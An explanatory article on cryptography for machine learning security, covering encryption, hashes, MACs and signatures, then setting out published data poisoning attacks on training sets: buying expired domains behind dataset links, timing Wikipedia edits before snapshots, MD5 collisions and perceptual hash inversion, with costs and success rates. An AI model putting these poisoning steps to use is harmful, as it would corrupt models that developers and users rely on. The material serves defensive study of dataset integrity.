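# Cryptography and cryptanalysis basics for securing machine learning systems

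## The cryptographic ideas the cases depend on

Cryptography is the study of techniques for protecting information from people who want to read it or tamper with it, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break those techniques. Both began with secret messages, but a small set of cryptographic tools now secures web connections, software updates and laptop disks. Developers of machine learning systems need the same tools wherever data or a model leaves the control of the people who made it.

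The first thing to protect in a machine learning system is its training data, the text, images or records from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the open web, but some consists of medical scans, private messages and other material that its owners never meant to publish. Training condenses the data into weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. A large model has billions of weights, which can cost many millions of dollars to produce, yet a thief can carry them away on a single disk. Developers distribute weights in model files, which also describe the network's structure and in some formats can contain executable code. A running model's traffic, the queries users send and the answers they receive, also needs protection.

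Cryptographers distinguish three goals. Secrecy means that an outsider learns nothing about the content. Integrity means that nobody can change the content undetected. Authenticity means that the content comes from the party whose name is on it. A hospital that trains a model on patient scans needs secrecy for the scans. Someone who downloads a free public model doesn't need secrecy, since anyone may read the file, but does need to know that nobody altered the weights in transit and that the named developer published them. People often pick a tool that achieves one goal and wrongly assume that it achieves the others.

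### Keys and attackers

An encryption scheme has three procedures. The first generates a key, the second uses the key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext), and the third uses the key to recover the plaintext. If sender and receiver use the same key, the scheme is symmetric. A modern symmetric key is a string of 128 or 256 random bits.

Kerckhoffs's principle states that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) traces the rule to an 1883 article on military ciphers and includes Claude Shannon's blunter version, "the enemy knows the system". Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) gives three practical reasons for the principle. First, a short key is easier to hide than a program thousands of times its size,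 which an insider can leak and an outsider can reverse-engineer. Second, a leaked key is far easier to replace than an algorithm. Third, a whole company can use one program with a different key for each pair of correspondents, instead of a different program for each pair. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for flaws, and a design that has survived years of such attention deserves more trust than one that nobody has examined.

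In machine learning, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows the network's architecture, the training code, the file format and every preprocessing step. It also shows why weights are awkward to keep secret, since they can run to hundreds of gigabytes and can't be replaced quickly after a leak. Encrypting them means guarding a 16-byte key instead of an enormous file, at least until someone has to decrypt the file to run the model.

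Cryptographers classify attacks by what the attacker has besides knowledge of the system. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only intercepted ciphertext. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has the plaintext of some of those messages. Known-plaintext attacks are realistic because much of what computers send is predictable. For example, a chat service may wrap every query in the same fixed fields, so anyone who has used the service knows how each encrypted message begins.

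In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks inputs and sees their encryptions under a fixed unknown key. Machine learning systems routinely allow something close to this. An attacker might type a prompt into a service that keeps encrypted logs and later steal the logs, or post a web page, wait for a developer to scrape it into an encrypted training set, and then get hold of the encrypted files. In both cases, the attacker has chosen a plaintext and obtained its ciphertext. A scheme meant for general use therefore has to withstand at least chosen-plaintext attacks.

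### The cost of guessing a key

The crudest attack on any cipher is to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tests 10^12 keys a second would need 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, or roughly 10^19 years, to try them all. On average the attacker would find the right key halfway through, but even that would take far longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years. A million such attackers dividing the keys among themselves would still need about 10^13 years to try every key.

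Security level measures the work that the best known attack needs, in bits, so 128-bit security means about 2^128 operations. Each additional bit doubles the work. The length of the key sets only an upper limit on the security level, because there may be a faster attack than trying every key. For example, the cipher in newspaper puzzles, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys. That is about 2^88, too many for a casual attacker to try. Yet its security level is close to zero, because anyone can solve it with a pencil by counting letters, since the most common symbol in a long English text probably stands for "e".

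The words "best known" in the definition matter too, because nobody has proved that there is no better attack on AES, the standard symmetric cipher, than the ones already known. *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a chapter of the online textbook for Berkeley's computer security course, says that the best known attack on AES is still essentially exhaustive search after more than two decades of study.

### What it means for encryption to be secure

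Cryptographers consider an encryption scheme secure if an attacker cannot use the ciphertext to compute anything about the plaintext that he could not have worked out without the ciphertext. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* explains why the weaker definitions that students tend to suggest are inadequate. If a scheme only had to keep attackers from finding the key, it could ignore the key and send the plaintext unencrypted. If it only had to keep them from finding the whole plaintext, it could reveal nine tenths of an employment contract, including the salary. Even if it had to hide every character, the ciphertext could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000.

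To make this precise enough to prove things about, they turn it into a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. If the ciphertext gives nothing away, then an attacker who knows that it contains one of two messages should be unable to tell which. The game runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker picks two different messages of equal length, M0 and M1, and gives both to the challenger.
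3. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts M0 or M1 accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may now submit any messages he likes and receive their encryptions under the same key, up to some practical number of requests. He may even submit M0 and M1 again.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the challenger encrypted in step 3.

Step 4 makes this a test against chosen-plaintext attacks. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so we measure how much better than that the attacker does. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* gives the usual formula for the attacker's advantage, |p1 − p0|, where p0 is the probability that he answers "M1" when the challenger encrypted M0, and p1 is the probability that he answers "M1" when the challenger encrypted M1.

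An attacker who ignores the ciphertext gives the same answer equally often in both cases, so p0 = p1 and his advantage is 0. An attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1. In general, the chance of a correct guess is ½ + ½(p1 − p0), so an attacker who guesses correctly 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

A scheme is considered secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. The definition allows a small advantage because an attacker can always guess a 128-bit key at random, test it on the ciphertext, and be right with probability 1/2^128. Formally, an advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

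The definition is demanding because it limits the attacker's resources but not his strategy. It also lets him choose the two messages, so it covers cases in which he already knows nearly everything about the message. If he cannot tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" when both are padded to the same length, he will not do better with a patient's diagnosis.

Step 2 requires messages of equal length because practical schemes produce longer ciphertexts for longer messages. Hiding length completely would mean padding every message to the size of the largest one. A scheme can therefore pass the test and still reveal exactly how long each message is. Length is a side channel, meaning that it leaks information by a route other than the message itself. Timing, power use and memory traffic are other side channels.

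### Why encryption must be randomised

Many natural designs lose this game at once. AES is a block cipher. Under a given key, it always encrypts the same 16-byte block to the same 16-byte output, and different blocks to different outputs. The obvious way to encrypt a longer message is to cut it into 16-byte blocks and encrypt them one by one, which is called electronic codebook (ECB) mode.

To beat ECB, an attacker submits as M0 a message made of two identical blocks and as M1 a message made of two different blocks. If the two halves of the returned ciphertext match, the challenger encrypted M0; otherwise, it encrypted M1. The attacker is right every time, so his advantage is 1, and he does not need step 4. The attack works because ECB turns repeated plaintext blocks into repeated ciphertext blocks. It does not break AES, and each block on its own remains as unreadable as before.

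Machine learning data is full of repetition. Suppose a developer prunes a network, setting many of its weights to zero to save computation, and then encrypts the weight file in ECB mode. With two bytes per weight, a block holds eight weights, and every block of eight zeros produces the same ciphertext block. A thief without the key can see where the large pruned regions are. If a table of training labels were encrypted the same way, with each label padded to one block, the thief could count how often each label occurs. In a fraud data set where 95 percent of the records are legitimate, he could tell that the rarer ciphertext stands for "fraud".

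Chaining the blocks together in a fixed way is not enough. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext fails, because the attacker can use step 4 to ask for the encryption of M0 and compare it with the ciphertext from step 3. *Symmetric encryption*, a set of UCSD lecture slides, warns, "Never, ever use ECB," and illustrates the problem with votes. If an eavesdropper knows that the first voter said yes, and the second voter's ciphertext is identical, then the eavesdropper knows that the second voter also said yes.

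Encryption therefore has to mix in something new each time. In counter mode, a standard method, the sender picks a value called a nonce for each message. He uses AES to encrypt the nonce combined with 1, then with 2, and so on, and joins the results into a keystream of random-looking bytes. He then combines the keystream with the message and sends the nonce unencrypted so that the receiver can regenerate the keystream. Because each message gets a new nonce, encrypting M0 twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts, and the attacker learns nothing by asking for M0 again in step 4. If the sender picks nonces at random, they should come from a cryptographically secure generator, whose next output nobody can feasibly predict from its earlier ones.

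### What happens when a keystream repeats

In counter mode, a nonce must never repeat under the same key, according to the slides of the American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* course. A repeated nonce produces the same keystream, and the consequence is easy to see with actual bytes.

The operation that combines message and keystream is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. XORing with the same value twice brings back the original, and this is how decryption works. Suppose that a company stores labels for a spam filter's training data and encrypts two of them, "spam" and "safe", with the same four bytes of keystream. In hexadecimal notation:

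| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1, "spam" | 73 | 70 | 61 | 6D |
| Keystream | 9C | 41 | E7 | 2B |
| Ciphertext 1 | EF | 31 | 86 | 46 |
| Message 2, "safe" | 73 | 61 | 66 | 65 |
| Keystream (reused) | 9C | 41 | E7 | 2B |
| Ciphertext 2 | EF | 20 | 81 | 4E |
| Ciphertext 1 XOR ciphertext 2 | 00 | 11 | 07 | 08 |
| Message 1 XOR message 2 | 00 | 11 | 07 | 08 |

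The last two rows are identical because both ciphertexts use the same keystream, and XORing them cancels it. The 00 in the first column shows that both labels start with the same letter. An eavesdropper who knows that the first label is "spam" can XOR 73 70 61 6D with 00 11 07 08 to get 73 61 66 65, which spells "safe". He can also XOR the first label with its ciphertext to recover the keystream, then use it to read any other message the company encrypted with the same keystream.

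With longer texts, the attacker does not need to know either message. Ordinary language is redundant enough that he can guess a common word in one text, check whether the guess produces sensible English at the same position in the other, and extend it from there. *Symmetric Encryption*, the page for one day of an introductory course at Stanford, includes this as a bonus programming exercise. If a developer encrypts two successive checkpoints of a model under the same key and nonce, the XOR of the two encrypted files is zero wherever the weights stayed the same, so a thief can see which parts of the network the latest round of training changed.

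If a keystream is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, the scheme is a one-time pad, and no amount of computing power will break it. For any ciphertext and any message of the same length, exactly one keystream connects them, and all keystreams are equally likely, so the ciphertext fits every message of that length equally well. But the two sides must first share a secret as long as everything they will ever send. Counter mode needs only a 16-byte key, but its security depends on AES and on the nonces.

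### Secrecy does not give integrity

A correctly used keystream hides a message but does not stop someone from changing it. Suppose a training record ends in the label "0", for harmless, which a computer stores as the byte 30. With a keystream byte of 5A, the ciphertext byte is 6A. An attacker who can write to the storage flips the last bit of that byte, turning it into 6B. When the owner decrypts the file, 6B XOR 5A gives 31, the character "1", so the harmless example is now labeled harmful. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original label to do this. Flipping the same bit in every record would invert the labels of the whole data set.

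Weights are just as exposed. The usual number formats use one bit for the sign, so flipping the corresponding ciphertext bit changes a weight of 0.5 to −0.5. The file still decrypts and the model loads without an error, and only the model's behaviour is different.

Counter mode still passes the indistinguishability game because the attacker in that game only reads and guesses. The game does not measure what would happen if he altered a ciphertext and sent it on to the receiver. Grenet's *Introduction to cryptology* gives the rule that, on any channel where someone may be tampering, authentication without encryption may be fine, but encryption alone never is.

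### Hashes and the birthday bound

The simplest tool for detecting changes to a file is a cryptographic hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the file. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. SHA-256, the most familiar example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint. Hashing uses no key, so anyone can compute the fingerprint.

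Hash functions resist three different attacks. In the first, the attacker has only a fingerprint and looks for any file that produces it. In the second, he has a particular file and looks for a different one with the same fingerprint. In the third, he is free to choose both files and looks for any two that share a fingerprint. Such a pair is called a collision, and finding one is much easier than carrying out either of the other attacks.

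The reason is the same as in the birthday puzzle. In a room of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair can match. Similarly, an attacker who hashes k files has about k²/2 pairs to compare. With an n-bit fingerprint, each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so a match becomes likely once k² is around 2^n, or k is around 2^(n/2). This is the birthday bound. The other two attacks take around 2^n attempts because each attempt has to match one particular target. *Cryptographic Hashes*, another chapter of the Berkeley textbook, therefore recommends pairing a 128-bit encryption key with a 256-bit hash, so that finding a collision takes about as much work as guessing the key. With a 64-bit fingerprint, an attacker could find a collision after about 2^32 (four billion) hashes, which an ordinary computer can compute in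 minutes.

Which attack matters depends on who made the file. Devadas (2026), in *One-Way Hash Functions*, notes that for checking whether a stored file has changed, it is enough that nobody can make another file with the same fingerprint as that one. The attacker did not choose the original, so he cannot use the birthday shortcut. But if the file's author may be the attacker, the hash function must resist collisions. Otherwise, he could prepare a harmless model and a sabotaged one with the same fingerprint, submit the harmless one for review, and swap in the other after the reviewer has approved the fingerprint. The older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer protect against this, since researchers have found collisions for both.

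A hash does not reliably hide the data it was computed from. Someone who suspects that a file contains one of a thousand possible texts can hash all thousand and compare the results with the file's hash. A hash also does not show where a file came from. If a website publishes a model file and its hash together, an intruder who can replace the file can compute a new hash and replace that as well. Checking the file against the hash can expose the replacement only if the hash reached the user by a route that the intruder does not control.

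### Message authentication codes and authenticated encryption

A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a tag computed from the message and a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches the tag to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message that arrived and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An intruder can still alter the message, but cannot produce the matching tag for the altered version without the key.

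MAC security is also defined by a game. The attacker can request tags for any number of messages he chooses, and he wins if he then produces a valid tag for a message he did not request. A MAC is secure if no attacker with realistic resources wins with more than negligible probability. With 128-bit tags, a single blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^128.

A MAC does not hide the message, which may be sent unencrypted with its tag. An intruder can also record a message and its tag and resend both later, and the tag will still be correct. If such replays matter, the message itself has to contain a date or serial number. Because both sides hold the same key, either could have produced the tag, so the receiver cannot use it to prove to a third party that the sender wrote the message.

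Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects any change to it. Wu's definition requires a scheme to be secure in the chosen-plaintext game. It also requires that an attacker who has seen any number of genuine ciphertexts cannot produce a new one that the receiver's software accepts. The label-flipping attack fails against such a scheme because decrypting the altered file produces an error instead of a wrong label.

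One sound way to build authenticated encryption is to encrypt the message with one key, compute a MAC of the ciphertext with a second key, and send both. The receiver checks the MAC first and decrypts only if it is correct. Computing the MAC of the plaintext and then encrypting the two together can be secure in theory. But *Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, also from the Berkeley textbook, points out that attackers have broken real systems built this way, because the receiver has to decrypt whatever arrives before checking it, and its error messages or response times can reveal something about the plaintext.

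Programmers rarely need to combine encryption and authentication themselves, because ready-made schemes such as AES-GCM do both in one step. These schemes can also authenticate unencrypted data that accompanies the message, for example a model's name and version number next to its encrypted weights. AES-GCM uses counter mode internally, so if a nonce repeats, the attacker gets the XOR of two messages, as in the table above. The attacker may also be able to forge tags, so a single repeat can compromise both secrecy and integrity. Even when used correctly, authenticated encryption doesn't hide the length or timing of messages.

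### Key exchange

The methods described so far require both sides to share a secret key. But a user who opens a chatbot's website for the first time shares no secret with the company that runs it, and anyone on the network between them can read their messages. Public-key exchange lets them agree on a secret key anyway. The classic method, by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, can be illustrated with small numbers.

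Both sides use a public prime number p and a public base g, here p = 23 and g = 5. The user's computer picks a secret number, say 7, and sends 5^7 mod 23, the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks a secret 9 and sends 5^9 mod 23, which is 11. The user's computer then raises the 11 it received to its own secret power and computes 11^7 mod 23, which is 7. The server computes 17^9 mod 23, which is also 7. The results match because both sides have computed 5^(7×9) mod 23, in a different order. That shared number, after some processing, becomes the key for symmetric encryption.

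An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 11. To find the shared number, he could look for the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23, and with a prime this small he can try all the possibilities by hand. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. When p has 2048 bits, no publicly known method solves it on ordinary computers in any reasonable time. A popular variant uses points on an elliptic curve instead of these remainders and works with much smaller numbers.

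Key exchange does not verify who is at the other end. Suppose an intruder sits between the user and the server and can read and change their messages. He intercepts the user's 17 and the server's 11 and sends each side a number of his own. The user then shares one key with the intruder, and the server shares a different key with him. He decrypts each message, reads or alters it, encrypts it again with the other key and passes it on without either side noticing. To prevent this, the server has to prove that the number it sent is its own.

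### Digital signatures

A digital signature provides that proof. It is a tag that the signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The server signs its half of the key exchange, and the user's browser checks the signature with the server's public key. The intruder can substitute his own number but cannot produce the server's signature for it.

The Berkeley chapter *Digital Signatures* describes signatures as essentially the public-key version of MACs. In the security game, which is nearly the same as for MACs, the attacker has the public key, can request signatures on messages of his choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. But the two differ greatly in practice. If a developer protected a public model file with a MAC, each of the million people who download it would need the secret key to check the tag, and could then make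 valid tags for other files. With a signature, they need only the public key, which doesn't let them sign anything. Because only the developer can sign, a signature can also convince a third party that the file came from the developer, which a MAC cannot do.

For large files, the signing software first computes a cryptographic hash and then signs the hash. The signature is therefore no more secure than the hash function, because if two files have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

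A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are safe. A developer can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data, and a thief who has stolen the private key can sign anything. The person checking the signature also needs the developer's real public key, since an intruder who passes off his own public key as the developer's can make his own signatures look genuine.

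### Hardness assumptions

Almost everything described here, apart from the one-time pad, depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that some mathematical problem takes too much computation to solve. For Diffie-Hellman, the problem is closely related to the discrete logarithm. For AES, the assumption is that nobody without the key can tell the cipher's output from a random scrambling of blocks. Proving these assumptions would require answering open questions about the limits of computation.

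A typical security proof in cryptography is conditional. It shows how to convert any successful attack on a scheme into a method for solving an underlying mathematical problem, so if the problem is hard, no such attack exists. This lets experts spend decades attacking one simply stated problem instead of examining hundreds of complicated schemes separately. When designers can choose which hardness assumption to rely on, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* recommends the simpler and better-studied one. A proof covers only the attacks that its definition of security covers. The same book describes smart cards that ran provably secure encryption, but whose keys were extracted by people who measured the cards' power consumption. The proof was correct, but its mathematical model did not include power consumption.

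An assumption that has held for decades can turn out to be wrong. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not name the algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the matter and advised people to assume that it concerns anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another widely used public-key method.

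This bears on the security levels given in older teaching material. *Diffie-Hellman key exchange*, from the Berkeley textbook, says that computing discrete logarithms modulo a 2048-bit prime or on a 256-bit elliptic curve is roughly as hard as searching for a 128-bit symmetric key. That was a fair summary of the best attacks known at the time. After the December disclosure, nobody outside a small group can say whether the two public-key figures still hold. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography (public-key algorithms designed to resist quantum computers), because those algorithms rest on different mathematics.

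## Hashes for datasets that change after release

A hash protects a training set only if the publisher releases the hash and the downloader checks the data against it. Before 2023, this almost never happened with large image datasets.

Most of those datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION assembled for training image models, is a list of more than five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user runs a program that downloads whatever is at each address. The list stays the same after release, but a website's owner can change the image at any time.

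*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two data poisoning attacks that exploit this kind of collection. Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the resulting model behaves.

### Buying expired domains

They called the first attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. It works as follows:

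1. The maintainer crawls the web, records the address and caption of each image, and publishes the list.
2. The owners of some of the listed websites stop paying for their domain names, which go back on sale.
3. The attacker reads the public list, finds the expired domains, and buys those that host the most listed images per dollar.
4. He sets up a server that returns images of his choice at the old addresses.
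5. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives his images, paired with the original captions.

The attacker does not need to break into anything or know when anyone will download the data. He can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but he can pick addresses whose captions suit his purpose.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in a range of datasets and checked prices with domain sellers. An attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in five of the datasets.

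| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
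| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the first domains visited had already expired.

To get the download figures, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged the visitors. To exclude search engines, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's listed images on the purchased domains and if at least half of its requests there were for listed images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

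They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose domains were for sale, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. In 60 percent of trials, the model put an image the researchers had chosen into the wrong category they had picked for it. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

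The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain had both changed hands and begun serving visibly different images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. But an edit made just before the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

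The timing is easy to predict because the program works through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia publishes its starting time. If the program reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes into the last snapshot, it will reach that article at roughly the same point in the next one. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the moment to within about half an hour. They allowed another half hour for uncertainty in their measurements and so assumed that a malicious edit would have to survive for about an hour. About 32 percent of the edits that volunteers eventually undo last longer than that.

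From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits to test this, and the estimate ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. A real attacker would probably poison a smaller share, but would also need far less than 6.5 percent. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because snapshots of smaller editions are more predictable.

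Hashes don't help here, because the malicious edit is already in the file when Wikimedia publishes it. The remedy is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90 percent of articles would be safe from a single edit. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

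### Checking every image against a hash

Split-view poisoning has a more complete solution. The maintainer computes each image's SHA-256 hash when first collecting it and publishes the hash next to the address and caption. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the hashes differ. An attacker who has bought the domain would need to find a different image with the same hash, which would take about 2^256 attempts.

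However, the check also rejects harmless changes, because SHA-256 depends only on a file's bytes. If a website shrinks its photographs to load faster, or saves them again with stronger compression, a person may not notice the difference, but the bytes change and so does the hash.

The file at an image's address often changes after a dataset is released. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who rejected every image whose hash had changed would have lost 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

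### What maintainers did

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, released SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Users have to turn the check on, and many probably won't, judging by two older face datasets. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

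LAION later also used its hashes to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse images. A Stanford researcher reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained such links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. According to LAION (2024), it compared its stored hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open the images. It released the cleaned dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B.

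Other publishers have been inconsistent about providing hashes. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image to guard against poisoning. Three other large datasets from 2023, all released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings, did not include hashes.

Dataset makers still publish addresses instead of content. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes this as the usual way to release image datasets collected from the web, and notes that a site owner can replace an image after the dataset's makers have recorded its address. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), researchers tried 372 million of DataComp's addresses and received a file from 76 percent of them. That figure would include any files sent from an attacker's server.

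Text datasets have the same problem. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, released a list of 122 million documents from German university websites. They withheld the text because European law is unclear about whether they may republish it. Each document's identifier is a hash of its extracted text, so users can check whether they have recovered the original. In August 2026, the team tried this on a sample:

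| | Web pages | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Still downloadable | 36% | 40% |
| File identical to the original | not reported | 23% |
| Extracted text identical to the original | 5% | 8% |

Many of the PDF failures occurred in unchanged files, because the software that reads text from scanned pages doesn't always produce the same output. Only 36 percent of the unchanged PDFs yielded the stored text. To detect tampering, publishers should therefore hash the raw file before any processing.

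### Merkle trees

The list of hashes also needs protection from tampering. For 400 million images, the SHA-256 hashes alone take up 12.8 gigabytes. A Merkle tree condenses them into a single 32-byte hash, called the root, which is short enough to print in a paper. Anyone who has the root can check one image without downloading the whole list.

Suppose a dataset has eight images. The maintainer hashes each image to get H1 to H8, then joins these hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, so that H12 is the hash of H1 followed by H2. This gives H12, H34, H56 and H78. Repeating this gives H1234 and H5678, and hashing those two together gives the root.

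A user who has downloaded image 3 and knows the root needs only three more hashes, H4, H12 and H5678. These are the proof, and they can come from anyone, even someone the user doesn't trust. He checks the image as follows:

1. He hashes the image he received to get H3.
2. He hashes H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. He hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. He hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root.

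Changing one byte of the image changes H3 and every hash computed from it. To get a false image accepted, the sender would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

With eight images, a proof needs three hashes because 2^3 = 8, and doubling the dataset adds only one more. A dataset of 400 million images needs 29 because it falls between 2^28 (about 268 million) and 2^29 (about 537 million). At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 928 bytes. Short proofs are useful for the biggest collections because, as Carlini and colleagues found, few users download a billion-image dataset in full and most take a smaller selection.

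A maintainer can detect a change to an image, its address or its caption by hashing all three together in the bottom row. LAION at first published hashes of each address and caption, which did not protect the image.

The user still has to get the root from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the Merkle tree logs that record website certificates. If a dishonest or hacked maintainer gave users different lists, they could find out by comparing roots.

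Small datasets can use simpler methods. *ScatSpotter* (2024) shares its photographs for training dog-waste detectors through networks that identify data by its hash instead of its location. Changed data has a different identifier, so nobody can quietly substitute it for the original.

### How MD5 collisions work

The protection hashes provide depends on the hash function. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION published SHA-256 hashes, but LAION mentions MD5 in its own account, and MD5 no longer resists collisions.

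Finding a collision in MD5's 128-bit hashes should take about 2^64 attempts by the birthday bound, but in 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found a much faster method. MD5 reads a file in 64-byte blocks and updates a 128-bit internal state after each one. Wang's team found how to construct two different sequences of blocks that leave MD5 in the same state. If the rest of the two files is identical, their final hashes are too. An ordinary laptop can now find such a pair in seconds.

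Later researchers extended the method to any two files, even ones that begin differently, by adding calculated blocks to each until the internal states match. Image formats allow data that viewing programs ignore, so an attacker can hide these blocks in two normal-looking pictures.

An attacker who runs a listed website can make a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, then swap them after the maintainer records the hash. MD5 hashes still protect against someone who buys an expired domain, because he didn't make the original picture, and making a different file that matches a given file's MD5 hash remains infeasible.

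SHA-256 protects against both. Researchers test it by attacking weakened versions with fewer than the full 64 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes its result as far from threatening full SHA-256, and by 2026 cryptanalysts had reached 35 steps. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) notes that the function has withstood more than twenty years of scrutiny.

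### Why perceptual hashes are not a substitute

Perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes, so they could accept many of the harmless images that SHA-256 rejects. Apple developed one, NeuralHash, to recognise known child abuse images. It uses a neural network to turn a picture into a short code that usually stays the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes of another kind.

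These hashes are convenient because they are designed to let different files share a code, but this tolerance also makes them insecure. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the code and gradually adjust a poisoned image until its code matches that of the original. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) cites successful attacks of this type on NeuralHash and on PDQ, another widely used perceptual hash. Carlini and colleagues concluded for this reason that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

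Tests on ordinary pictures can make a perceptual hash seem safer than it is. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.00 percent for NeuralHash across sampled pairs of non-matching images. That rate measures how rarely two pictures match by accident, but an attacker would try to make them match deliberately. Maintainers can still use perceptual hashes to sort changed images into those that look similar and those that look different, as long as they don't treat a match as proof that an image is safe.

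### Data that was harmful from the start

A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since the maintainer hashed it. If the data was already poisoned by then, the hash will still match.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how comments on web pages could poison a dataset before it is hashed. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive from which many developers take training text, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. They inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages and ran them through the usual processing. The text-extraction software kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimated 0.13 percent chance that an attempt to poison a page ends up in the training data.

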